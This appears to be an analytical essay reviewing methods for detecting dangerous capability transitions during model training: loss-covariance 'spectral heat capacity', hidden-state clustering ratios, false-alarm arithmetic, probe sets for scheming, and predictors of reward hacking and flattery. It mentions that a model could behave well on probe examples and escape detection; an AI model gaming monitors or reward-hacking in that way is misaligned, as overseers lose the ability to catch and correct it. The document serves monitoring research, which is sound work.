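The post *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, by a co-author of one proposed alarm, concludes that early detection is impossible for first-order transitions. This is slightly too strong, because training in the three-weight chain can stay in the old solution until β ≈ 0.236, where the curvature falls to zero and recovery slows without limit. The warning is missing only if noise carries the network across the barrier well before that point. The post also allows a partial exception for transitions that begin with a small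 seed of the new phase, as when a crystal starts to form. An observer might detect the seed before it spreads, although this is very difficult even in physical systems.

According to *Noise-robust Contrastive Learning for Critical Transition Detection in Dynamical Systems* (2025), many methods for early warning of critical transitions can fail on noisy data, because noise can hide the real signal or create meaningless sudden jumps. SGD is inherently noisy, and developers also change the learning rate during training, which alters the size of the fluctuations even if no transition is near.

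### Losses that rise and fall together

Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, look for coordination between the losses on individual examples. A new ability should help with many examples at once. When training starts to explore a direction that affects all of them, their losses should begin to move together, perhaps before the average loss has fallen. The cheaper version of the method works as follows:

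1. Choose a fixed set of examples, called the probe set.
2. At regular intervals during training, record the loss on each example.
3. Over a sliding window of recent measurements, calculate how strongly each pair of losses varies together, which gives a covariance matrix.
4. Find the eigenvalues of this matrix. Each one measures the size of an independent pattern of joint variation.
5. Track the variance of the eigenvalues, which Hennick and Corlouer call the *spectral heat capacity*, and treat a spike as the alarm.

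If the losses on four examples vary independently and equally, the eigenvalues might be 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the heat capacity is 0. If the losses start to move together, the eigenvalues might become 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their sum is still 4, but the heat capacity rises to 2.43. A second measure, the *participation ratio*, estimates how many patterns share the variation. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, and here it falls from 4 to about 1.2.

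Hennick and Corlouer prove that the heat capacity gives early warning of continuous transitions through critical slowing down. According to the post, the signal also preceded an abrupt kind of transition in deep linear networks, in which training finds a narrow valley in the loss and then moves quickly along it. The losses already fluctuate together while the network turns into the valley.

They tested the method on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment. The post reports that it worked in basically all of these settings without any tuning, which is a broad range for one signal. It also doesn't require knowing the final mechanism, which Nanda and colleagues needed to know for their progress measures.

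However, nearly all the tests used transitions that the researchers already knew about and could reproduce. They looked for a spike near the known transition, so the tests provide little evidence of how often the signal spikes when nothing important follows. The post also gives no lead times in steps. In emergent misalignment, the whole run is short and the gradient norm also peaks before the behaviour changes, so whether the warning is useful depends on the lead time.

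The heat capacity can also rise for mundane reasons. If all the losses fluctuate twice as widely but in the same pattern, every eigenvalue becomes four times as large and the heat capacity sixteen times as large. A change in the learning rate might cause this.

### A signal in the network's hidden states

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) tests whether a network's activations, also called *hidden states*, have spread out enough to divide into clusters. The method does not use losses.

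To do this, Yang attaches a separate clustering model that does not affect the network's training. It has several prototypes, each of which describes a round cloud of points, and all the clouds have the same adjustable width. At first the prototypes sit together at the average of the hidden states. Moving them apart slightly improves the fit only if

(largest variance of the hidden states) / (variance of each cloud) > 1.

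Suppose the hidden states have a variance of 4 in the direction where they vary most. Clouds with a variance of 5 are wide enough to cover them, so the prototypes stay together. Clouds with a variance of 2 are too narrow, so the prototypes separate. A transition in the strict sense occurs when the ratio of the hidden states' variance to the clouds' variance passes 1, but it occurs in the clustering model rather than in the network.

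The most striking lead time comes from grokking. Yang trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, using three random seeds per setting. The table gives the average step at which the ratio passed 1 and at which the network grokked.

| Weight decay | Share of data used | Ratio passes 1 | Network groks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 37 | 8,900 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 36 | 38,150 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 54 | 1,250 |
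| 0 | 30% | 36 | never (50,000 steps) |

The signal came more than 8,800 steps before grokking, but it also appeared in the runs that never grokked. It appeared at almost the same time at every level of weight decay, although the time to grok varied enormously. By the end, the ratio was higher in the runs without weight decay than in any run that grokked. Yang interprets the crossing as the point when a network becomes eligible to grok, and argues that together with the weight decay it predicts when grokking will happen. In these experiments, nearly all of the predictive power came from the weight decay. The ratio also passed 1 well before the network had memorised its training data, at around step 250, so it is hard to see the crossing as a sign that the general solution was forming.

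The other lead time comes from a ResNet-18 image network trained without labels on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. Yang changed the training procedure in several ways and compared each run with a healthy one. In two of them, the ratio diverged from the healthy run's at epoch 2, but the performance measure did not diverge until epoch 10. An eight-epoch warning could save a lot of computing. However, one of the two runs ended with much lower accuracy than the healthy run (25% against 55%) and the other with higher accuracy (70%), so the alarm did not distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones. Yang also did only one run of each kind and chose the alarm thresholds after seeing the results.

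Language models pose a further problem. In the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, the largest variance of the hidden states is about 380 times the average, so a clustering model attached to that layer starts with the ratio already above 1 and there is no crossing to observe. Yang instead studied the training of a sparse autoencoder on the language model's activations, which shows when the autoencoder's features form but not when the language model learned anything.

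### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose an alarm catches 90% of dangerous transitions and also goes off at 5% of other checkpoints. If a training run has 154 checkpoints, the number available for Pythia-1B, and exactly one contains a dangerous transition, the alarm will produce an average of 0.9 true alarms and about 7.7 false ones, so only about one alarm in ten will be real.

If only one training run in ten contains a dangerous transition, about 1% of alarms are real. Measuring ten times as often to catch faster changes would produce about ten times as many false alarms, although many would probably come in clusters.

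A more accurate alarm helps, but the improvement has to be large. With the error rates of Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, roughly 2% for both misses and false alarms, about one alarm in four would be real. To make half of them real while still catching 90% of the transitions, a developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. Requiring two alarms to agree would be enough if their errors were independent. With error rates of 5% each, both would give false alarms at only 0.25% of checkpoints, and about two-thirds of the joint alarms would be real. But two measurements of the same network probably won't make independent errors, because both can follow a trend across the whole model, as in Pythia-1B.

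Whether one in ten is good enough depends on what developers do after each alarm. Eight or nine extra rounds of testing seem acceptable in a long training run, but eight or nine long pauses probably aren't. Biderman and colleagues faced a similar choice in 2023, when they tried to forecast which training texts a model would memorise. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, they gave priority to catching every case, because a miss means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm only wastes a trial run that takes little compute. The same reasoning favours a sensitive alarm for dangerous abilities. It is less convincing for scheming, since the extra tests might not be able to distinguish a true alarm from a false one.

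### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that a dangerous ability may grow gradually. Timaeus says its programme is a good investment if many important structures form in transitions, and it made finding out whether they do one of its top priorities. It also says that crude measurements may miss transitions, so it starts with small systems. This is a sensible research plan, but a developer who relied on it would get no warning of abilities that form without a transition.

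The heat capacity might do better here. A reader of the post asked whether one eigenvalue would also come to dominate when a model learns a skill gradually. If so, the method detects coordinated learning rather than phase transitions, and could catch gradual changes too. But ordinary training involves a lot of coordinated learning, most of it harmless.

Another objection is that detecting a transition does not reveal what the model has learned. Hennick and Corlouer reply that the leading eigenvectors of their matrix can be interpreted directly, because they show which examples are moving together. If those examples were all questions about making poisons, a developer would know to examine what the model had learned about poisons. This works only for changes that affect the probe set. The post acknowledges this limitation and argues that every interpretable method shares it. It compares choosing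 the examples to the way quantum chemists choose a limited set of mathematical functions to approximate a molecule. With the wrong set, they can miss the breaking of a chemical bond.

A small random sample may be enough for modular arithmetic, but not for a large language model. A probe set for scheming might include examples of blackmail, goal-seeking and awareness of being tested, but nobody yet has a principled way to know whether these cover every relevant case. A model that behaved well on all these examples might also show no coordinated change in loss.

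Compute is a serious problem for the LLC, since each estimate can take thousands of sampling steps. The standard sampler also gave mostly negative estimates on Pythia-1B. Hennick and Corlouer have a better method, which takes less compute because it only needs the model's loss on the probe set. Measuring the loss takes roughly a third as much compute as a training step on the same number of examples, so measuring it every ten steps, on a probe set as large as a training batch, would add about 3% to the compute used for training.

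Setting the alarm threshold could cost more than running the alarm, because a developer would need several training runs to learn what normal variation looks like. Nobody repeats a frontier training run for that purpose. Developers could use smaller models instead if abilities appeared in a predictable order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages across random seeds, although some runs differed substantially. Baherwani and colleagues found much wider differences in timing on their tasks, so a threshold based on one or two practice runs could easily be wrong.

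### Monitoring known problems

Developers can also watch for particular failures instead of transitions in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work from 2026 on *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn high rewards while people find its answers worse. Abahana and colleagues predicted it from ordinary training records, such as how uncertain the reward model was, how much training had changed the model and how varied its outputs were. Their predictor ranked a case that led to reward hacking above one that did not 82% of the time.

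The full cycle of measuring, intervening and retesting has come closest to working in fine-tuning, though only for traits that researchers name in advance, such as a tendency to flatter users. From a plain description of the trait, they can find a corresponding direction in a model's activations. Movement along this direction during fine-tuning correlates strongly with changes in the trait. Adding the direction to the activations during training makes the model less likely to acquire the trait, and the same direction can identify training examples likely to produce it before training starts.

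Some developers may have stronger safeguards than they have published. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models are much harder to fine-tune than comparable open models, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that OpenAI has not fully disclosed how it trained them to be safe.
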